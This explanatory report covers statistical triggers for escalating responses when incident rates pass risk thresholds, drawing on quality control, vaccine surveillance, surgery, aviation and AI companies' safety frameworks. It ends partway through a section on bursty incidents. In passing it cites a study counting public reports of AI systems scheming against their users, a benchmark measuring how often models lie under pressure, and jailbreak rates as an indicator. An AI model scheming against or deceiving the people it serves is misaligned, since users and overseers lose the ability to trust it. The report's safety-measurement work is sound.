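# Using statistical significance tests to trigger escalation under risk thresholds

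## What a statistical trigger is and what it is made of

A statistical trigger is a written rule that bases a response on a calculation. An organisation or regulator counts harmful events and calculates the probability of a count at least that high if the underlying risk were still tolerable. If that probability is below a cutoff chosen in advance, it escalates to a stronger response, which can range from an investigation to a suspension. Manufacturers have used rules of this kind to monitor production lines for about a century, and public health agencies use them to monitor new vaccines. More recently, researchers have begun to apply the same methods to incidents involving AI systems.

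Counts of rare events rise and fall even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. Suppose a body has promised to act if harm exceeds a limit, and this quarter's count of incidents is higher than last quarter's. The count alone can't show whether the system has become more dangerous or the rise is due to chance. If the body reacts to every rise, it will spend much of its effort on chance variation, but waiting until nobody could doubt that the risk has increased will let harm continue in the meantime.

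People judge this badly by eye. In July 2008 four people were killed in separate incidents in London on a single day, and a BBC correspondent said that it "could be a statistical freak". The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had studied the pattern of murders in the city, disagreed. He said in the magazine *Significance* that London should expect such a day about once every three years, and that they had been happening about that often (The Register, 2009).

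This report uses one invented example throughout. A firm runs a system that gets the same amount of use every quarter. The firm has decided that it can tolerate four severe incidents a quarter, and it fears that the rate will double to eight. Four is a true rate, meaning the average over many quarters if conditions stayed the same. The firm cannot observe the true rate directly and sees only each quarter's count, which will often differ from four even when the true rate is exactly four.

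### From a limit to a response

A trigger has six parts. The first is the risk threshold, which is the level of risk that an organisation or regulator has said it will not exceed. Setting one means making a value judgement (how much harm, to whom, in return for what) and committing to it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the Bank of England, which requires financial firms to set "impact tolerances" that mark the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. The paper also shows how a threshold's wording can stop the rest of the trigger from working. For example, the EU's AI Act treats serious harm to a person's health as a reportable incident, but developers have no measure of seriousness to apply.

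Since nobody can observe risk itself, the next part is an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as severe incidents per quarter. The analyst translates the threshold into a definition of the event to count, a period to count over, and a tolerated rate, which is the highest true value of the indicator that is compatible with the threshold. To define the event, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose that analysts fill in the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, and changing any of them changes the count. In their example, the analyst starts with conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, narrows these to the ones in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts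 how many per calendar year have the system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

Exposure is the amount of use in which the events could have happened, such as miles driven, doses given or sessions held. It is calculated from usage records and serves as the denominator that turns a count into a rate. Without it, a doubling of crashes looks like a deterioration even if the miles driven have also doubled. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count combines the scale of use, the harm per unit of use and people's readiness to report. How well analysts can separate these depends on the field. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomous-vehicle incidents by the autonomous miles in California's official records. For deepfakes, it had to rely on the number of "stars" that programmers had given the main open-source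 tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is at best a loose guide to how many deepfakes people make. The running example holds exposure constant to make the other parts easier to see, although exposure is this steady in few real deployments.

The test takes the count, the exposure and the tolerated rate, and gives a probability, or a yes or no derived from one. This result alone does not oblige anyone to act. The trigger turns it into an instruction by specifying the data, the date on which someone will look at them, the probability that counts as too low, and the person who must then act. For the firm in the example, the trigger might read: "If the count for a completed quarter is significant at the 5 per cent level, the head of safety opens an investigation within seven days."

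The last part of a trigger is the response, which turns an instruction into action, usually in steps. For example, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network through which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health insurers study patient records, monitored a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox after its licensing in 2005. Analysts expected some seizures, because the older measles-mumps-rubella vaccine also caused them. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that the seizure risk was about twice that in children who received the older vaccine and the chickenpox vaccine as separate injections (a relative risk of 1.98, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.43 to 2.73). The official advisory committee changed its recommendation only after confirmatory analyses. The CDC then advised separate injections for the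 first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months unless a parent preferred the combination. The statistical signal thus led to an inquiry, and the inquiry led to a restriction well short of withdrawal. The analysts compared the combined vaccine's risk with an existing, accepted risk rather than with zero, which is how a tolerated rate works.

### What the test computes

To say how improbable a count is, an analyst needs a model of how counts vary by chance. For rare events the usual one is the Poisson distribution. It applies when events occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate, and it needs only one input, the mean number of events per period, which statisticians write as λ. The probability of exactly *k* events in a period is then

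P(*k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

Understanding Uncertainty's *A predictable pattern of murder?* applies the formula to murders in London, which averaged 0.44 a day over three years. The formula gives no murders on about 64 per cent of days, one on 28 per cent, two on 6 per cent and three on just under 1 per cent. It gives four on about one day in a thousand, or once in a little under three years. Each killing had its own causes, but the total across more than seven million people followed a regular pattern. Straight Statistics' *London Murders*, which introduces the original article by Spiegelhalter and Arthur Barnett, calls this a "predictable pattern".

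In a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation (the typical departure from the mean) is the square root of the mean. With a mean of 100 events it is 10, or a tenth of the mean, and with a mean of 9 it is 3, or a third. So the rarer the event, the larger the swings that chance alone produces relative to the count. This is a problem for safety regimes because the events most important to catch are severe and, hopefully, rare.

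The test then starts from a null hypothesis, which the analyst assumes is true when doing the calculation. In medical research, the null hypothesis is most often that a treatment has no effect. For a trigger, it is that the true rate is no higher than the tolerated rate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) calls this form a one-sided or dividing hypothesis. For the firm, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is four a quarter or less. The analyst calculates at exactly four because that rate is the most likely of all the tolerable rates to produce a high count.

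The p-value is the probability of getting a count at least as high as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the model were true. A small p-value means the count would be surprising under those assumptions.

People very often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If the firm's analyst reports a p-value of 0.03, that does not mean there is a 3 per cent chance that the system is still within tolerance. Calculating that chance would require an estimate of how likely a deterioration was before anyone looked at the count, which the p-value does not include. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants and found this misreading, along with several others, in every group surveyed, including people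 with substantial statistical training. A board that hears "p = 0.03" will quite probably take it to mean "97 per cent certain that things have got worse", and whoever drafts a trigger should plan for that. The p-value also does not measure the size of an increase, since with enough exposure a trivial excess over the tolerated rate yields a very small p-value.

Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value does not show which of a test's assumptions has failed. The true rate may have risen, but the exposure figure may also be out of date, or people may have begun to report what they used to ignore. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of AI systems acting against the intentions of the people using them. Between two 32-day periods four months apart, for example, incidents rose from 2.0 to 10.0 a day, with a p-value of about five in a trillion. That rules out chance,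 but people may simply have been talking more about the subject. To check this, the paper also measured online discussion over the same interval. Posts about scheming grew 1.72 times and negative posts about AI 1.39 times, much less than the nearly fivefold growth in incidents. This comparison is better evidence of a real increase than the p-value is, though it cannot exclude a change in which incidents people thought worth posting.

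The same study shows how much the p-value depends on the model. A Poisson model of the daily counts gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴² for the upward trend. But the counts varied more than a Poisson model assumes, as happens when one cause produces several incidents at once. A second model that allowed for the extra variation still supported the trend, but much more weakly, with a p-value of 0.006.

To turn a p-value into a decision, the organisation needs a significance level. This is the highest probability the test allows of a false alarm, in which the trigger fires when the true rate is tolerable. The organisation has to choose the level before it sees the data, and the convention is 5 per cent. Lytsy and colleagues trace the p-value and the significance level to two different schools. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in a particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson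 wanted a rule of behaviour that would limit how often errors occur over many uses, and they made no claim about whether any single verdict was right. A trigger is a rule of this second kind. With a 5 per cent level, it will fire in at most about 5 per cent of cases over many tests when the true rate is tolerable, but this does not mean that any given alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being false.

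The opposite error is the false negative, in which the trigger does not fire although the true rate is above the tolerated rate. Power is the probability that the test fires when the true rate has a stated, excessive value, so someone must choose that value before power can be calculated. The firm chose eight, so the power of its test is the probability of an alarm in a quarter when the true rate is eight. If the firm lowers the significance level to avoid false alarms, it loses power. It can have both fewer false alarms and more power only by collecting more data, which for rare events generally means waiting longer.

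When a test has low power, the absence of a trigger does not establish safety. A p-value above the significance level shows only that the count would not be unusual if the rate were tolerable, and the same count might be just as ordinary if the rate were far too high. In small studies, as Greenland and colleagues put it, even large effects may be "drowned in noise". It is therefore a mistake to treat every non-significant quarter as compliant.

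### Rate triggers and single-event triggers

The triggers discussed so far are rate triggers, which fire when someone judges that events are happening too often. Banks use them for fraud because a large bank always has some, so it compares losses with a baseline and escalates when they pass a set tolerance. A single-event trigger fires on any one event of a specified kind, regardless of frequency. For example, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Some AI laws also contain a few rules of this type.

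Gomez and colleagues explain why triggers based on rates and triggers based on single events cannot replace each other. On their reading of OpenAI's figures, roughly 500,000 people a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. A rule that fired on any such case would fire constantly and soon become meaningless, while a rule that ignored individual cases would never fire. They argue that the useful signal is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. For an event like the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), they reason that one case should be enough, because the time to intervene is short and it would be absurd to wait for a second theft in order to estimate a rate.

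### Where the method comes from

The rate trigger began in factories. On 16 May 1924, Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories issued a memorandum with a sketch of what NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* describes as a modern control chart, and in 1931 he published a book on the method. A control chart plots a measurement from a production process over time between two limits. Engineers treat points inside the limits as ordinary variation and look for a specific cause when a point falls outside them. Abraham Wald later developed sequential tests, which an inspector could consult after every item instead of waiting for a sample of fixed size, and published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). These tests matter for triggers because incident reports also arrive one at a time.

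Medicine adopted the tools after two delays in acting on harmful products. Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus, became available in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999 voluntary reports pointed to intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and formal studies later put the risk in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination at more than twenty times the normal level. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew it. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, by some accounts up to four years after its cardiac risks became visible. Davis describes how, in 2003, researchers replayed old records from the Vaccine Safety Datalink week by week, as if they were just coming in, and detected the Rotashield problem relatively easily with a sequential test borrowed from industry. Live monitoring began in 2005. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine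 Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports that both the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration now run such systems. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes the basic operation, in which the analyst repeatedly compares a test statistic with a signalling threshold as data accumulate.

Statistical triggers have only recently been applied to AI, and this use is contested. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies a sequential test to a database of individual complaints about a system, to check whether any group of people makes up a much larger share of the complaints than of the users. On vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to fare worse, with only a fraction of the data used to discover them originally. Abraham and colleagues corrected press-based incident counts for exposure,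 media attention and late reporting, but still judged the result inadequate for determining risk. They concluded that informed experts should decide "rather than algorithmic count-based triggers". Their autonomous-vehicle series had 75 incidents in 128 months, and 57 per cent of the months had none.

These two findings rest on different kinds of data. Abraham and colleagues worked from catalogues of newsworthy accidents. Dai and colleagues expressly exclude such catalogues and require reports from individuals about one named system. The sceptical result therefore counts most against triggers that outsiders might build on press reports. A developer that logs its own incidents and usage is much better placed to run a rate trigger, but Gomez and colleagues observe that developers also have the least institutional incentive to report what they see.

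## From a risk threshold to a rate that can be tested

The firm in the running example tolerates four severe incidents a quarter. An analyst has to derive that figure from a limit on some harm, such as deaths. The test assumes the figure is right, so if the analyst gets it wrong, every p-value that follows is calculated against the wrong rate.

### The steps from a harm to a count

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, set out these steps for AI developers, borrowing from nuclear power and aviation. They begin with a "risk tolerance", their term for a risk threshold. They prefer developers to express it as probability times severity per unit of time, for example less than a given chance per year of a given sum in economic damage. Where nobody can quantify the severity, they accept a described scenario with a numerical probability, such as a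 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The next step is to build a risk model, which breaks the path from the system's behaviour to the harm into separate events and estimates how likely or how large each one is. Nuclear engineers build such models from event trees, which work forward from an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure. AI developers have few accidents to learn from, so Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts. Experts might judge which cybersecurity task an AI model would have to perform before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points.

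The developer uses the risk model to decide what to measure. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, and a key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. The developer sets a threshold for each, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. The risk tolerance and one of the thresholds together determine the other threshold. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, must have level 3 protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent. A developer that can't provide this protection must pause development. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that establishing such quantitative links with current methods "remains challenging".

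Cybench scores come from laboratory tests, but a rate trigger needs counts that accumulate while people use the system. Some of the indicators that Campos and colleagues propose are of this kind. One is the number of interactions per month in which a user gets round the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Another is the number of real-world incidents that a developer finds in its usage logs.

### A worked example

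Suppose the firm's system answers health questions in 20 million sessions a quarter, and a severe incident is one in which dangerous advice reaches a user. The board will accept at most a 10 per cent chance in any year that such advice leads to a death. All figures here are invented.

If deaths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of μ a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ). Setting this to 0.10 gives μ = 0.105, or about one death every nine and a half years. The firm's risk model says that one severe incident in 300 ends in a death, so the board's limit allows 0.105 × 300 = 31.6 incidents a year, or 7.9 a quarter. The firm believes that it records half of them. The tolerated rate for recorded incidents is therefore 3.95 a quarter, which the firm rounds to four, or one for every five million sessions. As a formula,

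tolerated count per quarter = μ · *n* · *d* / 4

where *n* is the number of incidents per death and *d* is the share of incidents that the firm records.

The control indicator measures a filter that screens the system's draft answers. If the system drafts 160 dangerous answers a quarter and the filter stops 95 per cent of them, eight reach users and the firm records four. If the filter's success rate falls by just five percentage points, to 90 per cent, sixteen reach users and the firm records eight, which is the doubling it fears.

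The table shows what happens to the tolerated rate when one link changes and the others stay as they were.

| Link | Firm's figure | Changed to | Effect on what the firm can tolerate per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable chance of a death in a year | 10% | 5% | 1.9 recorded incidents instead of 4 |
| Severe incidents per death | 300 | 100 | 1.3 recorded incidents instead of 4 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 50% | 25% | 2.0 recorded incidents instead of 4 |
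| Share of dangerous drafts stopped | 95% | 90% | 80 dangerous drafts instead of 160; still 4 recorded incidents |
| Sessions | 20 million | 40 million | Still 4 recorded incidents, but half the rate per session |

The number of incidents per death makes the largest difference here, and the firm knows least about it because it could only measure it well after many deaths. Suppose the firm records four incidents in a quarter. If the tolerated rate is four per quarter, the probability of a count at least that high is 57 per cent, and the count would not prompt an investigation. If the tolerated rate is really 1.3, the probability is between 4 and 5 per cent, and the same count should trigger an investigation at the 5 per cent level. The significance level does not protect against a wrong figure in the calculation of the tolerated rate, and errors in these figures multiply. With 100 incidents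 per death and only 25 per cent of incidents recorded, the firm could tolerate about two recorded incidents every nine months.

The last row of the table assumes that the board's limit applies to a year, so when use doubles, the tolerated count stays at four incidents a quarter and the risk per session has to halve. If the board had set a limit per session instead, doubled use would allow eight incidents a quarter and twice as many expected deaths. Either choice can be reasonable, but the board has to state in the threshold which one applies.

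### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Many thresholds in AI governance are not limits on harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold, and only one of them leads to a tolerated rate.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can forecast a model's training compute early and calculates it once. The result has no random variation, so a significance test does not apply. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

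A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Evaluations of ability produce counts, such as the number of challenges a model solves, and those counts have sampling error. But the developer decides once for each model or version whether it has reached the described level, usually by weighing several kinds of evidence. Repeating the evaluation makes the score more precise, but it doesn't measure how often people are harmed.

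A risk threshold limits the harm itself. It might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. An analyst can convert such a limit into a tolerated rate of events if the events, or the steps that lead to them, happen often enough to count. There is no such series of events for a harm like a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon, so the developer has to rely on a one-off expert estimate. Rate triggers therefore suit a fairly narrow set of harms, those that have a risk threshold and whose precursors appear often enough in the logs.

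Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside conditions, such as who is trying to misuse the system. Because the thresholds are not directly tied to particular accidents, developers also find it harder to justify how strong a safeguard needs to be. In the worked example, they have a figure for what the system can do but none for incidents per death.

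Ziosi and colleagues raise a second problem, the choice of baseline. Many developers assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to an existing level, but they differ over whether that level is human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparison with an accepted risk can work well, as it did for the combined measles vaccine, where the baseline was an established product. But if each company compares its model with a rival's latest one, the tolerated rate can rise gradually across the industry without any company exceeding it.

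### What AI developers have written down

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published limits that a statistician could test. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December 2025, the company made deployment conditional on two rates. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, on an internal benchmark that xAI had developed with the organisation SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

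xAI attached no sample size or margin of error to either limit, and this matters more than it might seem. Suppose that the biology and chemistry benchmark had 200 restricted queries. A model with a true answer rate of 6 per cent, which is over the limit, would still answer nine or fewer of them, and so pass, about 23 per cent of the time. With 2,000 queries it would pass less than 3 per cent of the time. The limit is the same in both cases, but the larger benchmark is a much stricter test. xAI could also have chosen to compare the limit with the upper end of the range consistent with the results instead of with the measured rate, which would make a small benchmark harder to pass.

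Errors can come from grading as well as from small samples. For a separate set of harmful queries, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes testing on thousands of questions in several languages, with another AI model grading the responses. More questions would reduce chance variation, but they would not correct a mistake that the grader tends to repeat.

xAI also didn't specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out. According to a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, xAI reasoned that the MASK result of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, posed no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, although the limit contained no exception for coding models. The critic considers the limits nearly meaningless as evidence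 of safety, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would have met the second one.

xAI has since removed both numbers. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June 2026, commits the company to applying acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and reaching "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were. That could cover sampling error, but xAI doesn't mention it or explain how large the margin should be. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) lists violation rates of 0.00 on ordinary harmful requests, up to 0.02 under jailbreaks and 0.30 on a test of harmful tasks for AI agents. The table gives these rates without margins of error, and the framework has no number to compare them with.

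The most detailed industry-wide evidence is a grading exercise by the research organisation SaferAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 per cent. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The scores cover only what each framework commits the company to, so a company with good private practice and a vague document would score badly. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers, so the scores measure how closely each company's framework matches one group's ideal.

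Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Almost every company scored below 10 per cent, and the highest scores were 22 per cent for Meta, 16 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. Several companies described the severity of the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its figure at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta described catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. None of the twelve companies combined a severity with a probability, and without a probability a company can't continue the calculation in the worked example beyond its first line.

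Stelling and colleagues also found no company that scored above 10 per cent on numerical limits for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. xAI had already stated a limit of 1 in 20 by then, so the grading may be a little harsh on that point. OpenAI had a measurable threshold for one capability, AI self-improvement, but it was based on the speed of progress rather than a rate of harmful events. The threshold was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

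Most large developers have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, after the grading closed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* still links its thresholds to outcomes, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) outlines processes that can incorporate better evaluations as they mature. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

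This has happened even though companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). xAI's 2026 framework uses the Code's terms throughout but contains fewer numbers than the one it replaced.

### Aviation's one in a billion

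People who want numerical limits for AI often cite aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

The figure was derived in much the same way as the firm's. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from the 1970s, when there were roughly four accidents per million flight-hours worldwide. Aircraft systems were assumed to cause a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. To improve safety, the objective was set at less than one per ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each is allowed a hundredth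 of that rate, or one per billion hours, though the tenth and the hundred are both round numbers.

A rate trigger would be impractical at this limit, because a fleet that flew ten million hours a year and sat exactly at the limit would average one such failure from a given cause every hundred years. Engineers therefore show compliance by analysing the design. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a method for calculating an average probability per flight-hour and a section on justifying the assumptions and data used. Since the precise limit is a calculated design target, a regulator who wanted to test accident counts would have to use the coarser overall rate.

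In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, nuclear power and aviation at a summit in France. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which summarises the discussion, gives two reasons why participants doubted that AI could have limits like aviation's. Frontier systems are new by definition and keep changing, with little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes their risks difficult to estimate. Both reasons also make it harder to turn a risk threshold into a rate that can be tested. If a system changes every few months, an estimate of its incidents per death may be out of date while the system is still in use. And while one flight-hour is fairly similar to the next, one session with a general-purpose system might involve a poem and another a pathogen, so a rate per session averages over very different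 dangers.

Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The aviation figure supports them, since it too began with rough assumptions. Limits in other industries vary widely but still work. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US nuclear operators must show a risk of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, while France sets a limit ten times stricter. Britain relies less on numbers and asks operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

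Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that commits to a risk limit in advance can't so easily decide, once it has a model to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. They also argue that the limit gives people a reason to act on risk estimates and leaves the company free to change its safeguards as better ones appear. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. For example, xAI had written down two limits that its revision removed, so outsiders can see that they are gone.

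However, Koessler and colleagues point out that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. In the worked example, the firm's analyst could raise the tolerated count from four a quarter to about twelve just by assuming 900 incidents per death instead of 300, and no later test would reveal the change. This objection is strongest when the same company sets the limit and supplies the estimates, as AI companies mostly do. In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies have to convince the agencies that they meet it.

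Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. That seems about right for a trigger. A tolerated rate derived using an uncertain figure at every step is good enough to start an investigation, as long as the firm publishes the steps so that others can challenge them, but it is a weak basis for an automatic suspension.

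## Testing one count, and how much it misses

The firm can work out its trigger before any incidents occur. For each possible count, the analyst adds up the Poisson probabilities of that count and every higher one, assuming a true rate of four a quarter. The trigger is the lowest count for which this total is 5 per cent or less. Statisticians call this test exact because it uses the Poisson formula rather than an approximation. The table gives the totals for counts near the limit at true rates of four, eight and twelve a quarter.

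| Count in the quarter | Probability if the true rate is 4 | If it is 8 | If it is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11.1% | 68.7% | 95.4% |
| 8 or more | 5.1% | 54.7% | 91.0% |
| 9 or more | 2.1% | 40.7% | 84.5% |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | 28.3% | 75.8% |

Eight incidents fall just short of significance, so the trigger is nine. Because counts are whole numbers, no trigger gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5 per cent, and a trigger of nine gives 2.1 per cent. This makes the test stricter than the firm intended, which reduces its power.

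If the true rate doubles to eight, the test fires in 41 per cent of quarters and misses the other 59 per cent. At twelve, it fires in about 85 per cent. Some of the missed quarters contain evidence of the doubling. A count of seven, for example, is more than twice as likely at a true rate of eight as at four (14 per cent against 6), but the test does not fire because seven incidents are not unusual enough at a rate of four.

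Surgery has the same problem. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) calculated how often such figures would expose a dangerous surgeon, using a limit that a surgeon with average results has a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding by bad luck. For colon cancer surgery, the national death rate within 90 days was 3 per cent, and the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years. With that caseload, a surgeon with three times the national death rate would have only about a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Raising the chance to 90 per cent would take more than 200 operations. For thyroid surgery, where 0.08 per cent of patients died, few surgeons would operate often enough in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting even five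 times that rate.

Across the six procedures that Harrison and colleagues studied, only one surgeon had unacceptable results. This did not surprise them, given the low power, and they concluded that a result within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. Stricter tests miss even more. According to *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent identifies a surgeon who performs 50 operations a year as an outlier only if the surgeon's death rate exceeds five times the average.

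### Waiting for more events

The most obvious way to gain power is to count for longer. The next table shows how much power the firm gains from longer windows if the rate doubles at the start of the window and stays doubled.

| Window | Tolerated count | Trigger | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting a doubling | Incidents recorded on average if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 8 |
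| 6 months | 8 | 14 | 3.4% | 73% | 16 |
| 9 months | 12 | 19 | 3.7% | 87% | 24 |
| 12 months | 16 | 24 | 3.7% | 94% | 32 |

A year's count gives a good test, but by the end of the year the firm will have recorded about 16 severe incidents beyond the number it can tolerate. Since it records only half of all severe incidents, about 32 extra ones will have reached users. The 94 per cent chance of an alarm also assumes that the rate is doubled for the whole year. If the rate doubles halfway through, the count includes six normal months and the chance falls to 53 per cent. The firm could also test each quarter, though each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

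Heavier use of the system makes a rise in the incident rate easier to detect only if it brings more incidents. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests for an association between a rare event and another variable. When the number of events stayed fixed, a larger total sample did not improve power, which stayed between 50 and 60 per cent for two standard tests. With 500 events, every test had a power of 100 per cent. Likewise, if the tolerated count for the firm's trigger is four, the figures in the tables are the same whether those four incidents come from 20 million sessions or 20,000.

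Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend measuring outcomes that occur often, and analysing rare ones by hospital rather than by surgeon. Suppose the firm could count a milder kind of incident with a tolerated rate of 40 a quarter. If that rate doubled, a test at the 5 per cent level would trigger escalation in more than 99 per cent of quarters. But the milder incidents have to rise and fall with the severe ones, which adds an assumption to the firm's risk model that may be wrong.

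### Waiting for the second catastrophe

The firm could also try to test deaths directly. The board's limit came to about one death in ten years, or 0.1 a year. At that rate, the probability of at least one death in a year is

1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%

If the true rate is exactly at the limit of one death every ten years, the probability of at least one death in a year is about 10 per cent. This is above 5 per cent, so a 5 per cent test on yearly counts does not trigger escalation after one death. The probability of two or more is 0.5 per cent, so the test triggers escalation only after a second death in the same year. Even if the true rate is ten times the limit, at one death a year, the test triggers escalation in only 26 per cent of years. If the true rate is double the limit, it does so in fewer than 2 per cent.

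An approximate test can hide this result. A common shortcut treats counts as normally distributed and sets the 5 per cent limit at 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. For a mean of four incidents a quarter, the limit is 7.3, so the trigger is eight incidents and the false alarm rate is 5.1 per cent, close to the intended level. For a mean of 0.1 deaths a year, the limit is 0.62, so the first death triggers escalation and the false alarm rate is 9.5 per cent, almost double the intended level. *The uniformly most powerful test of statistical significance for counting-type experiments* warns that such approximations break down when there are few events. A firm may have good reason to act on the first death, but it should choose that rule deliberately rather than adopt it through an approximation error.

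Changing the window can also change whether a result is significant. At the tolerated rate, the probability of at least one death over six months is 4.9 per cent, so a single death is significant. Over ten years the probability is 63 per cent, so a single death is unsurprising. An analyst who chooses the window after the death can get either result, so the firm has to set the window beforehand.

The test also cannot show that the firm is within its limit. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 deaths a year, it would take about 30 years without a death for the probability of such a record to fall to 5 per cent. A rate trigger is close to useless for events this rare, and a firm that cannot accept a second death needs a single-event trigger.

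### Incidents that come in bursts

All these figures assume that incidents occur independently. In practice one faulty update might cause several dangerous answers in the same week. Analysts often describe such counts with the negative binomial distribution, which has the same kind of mean as the Poisson but a larger variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the mean is *m*, then

variance = *m* + *m*² / *r*

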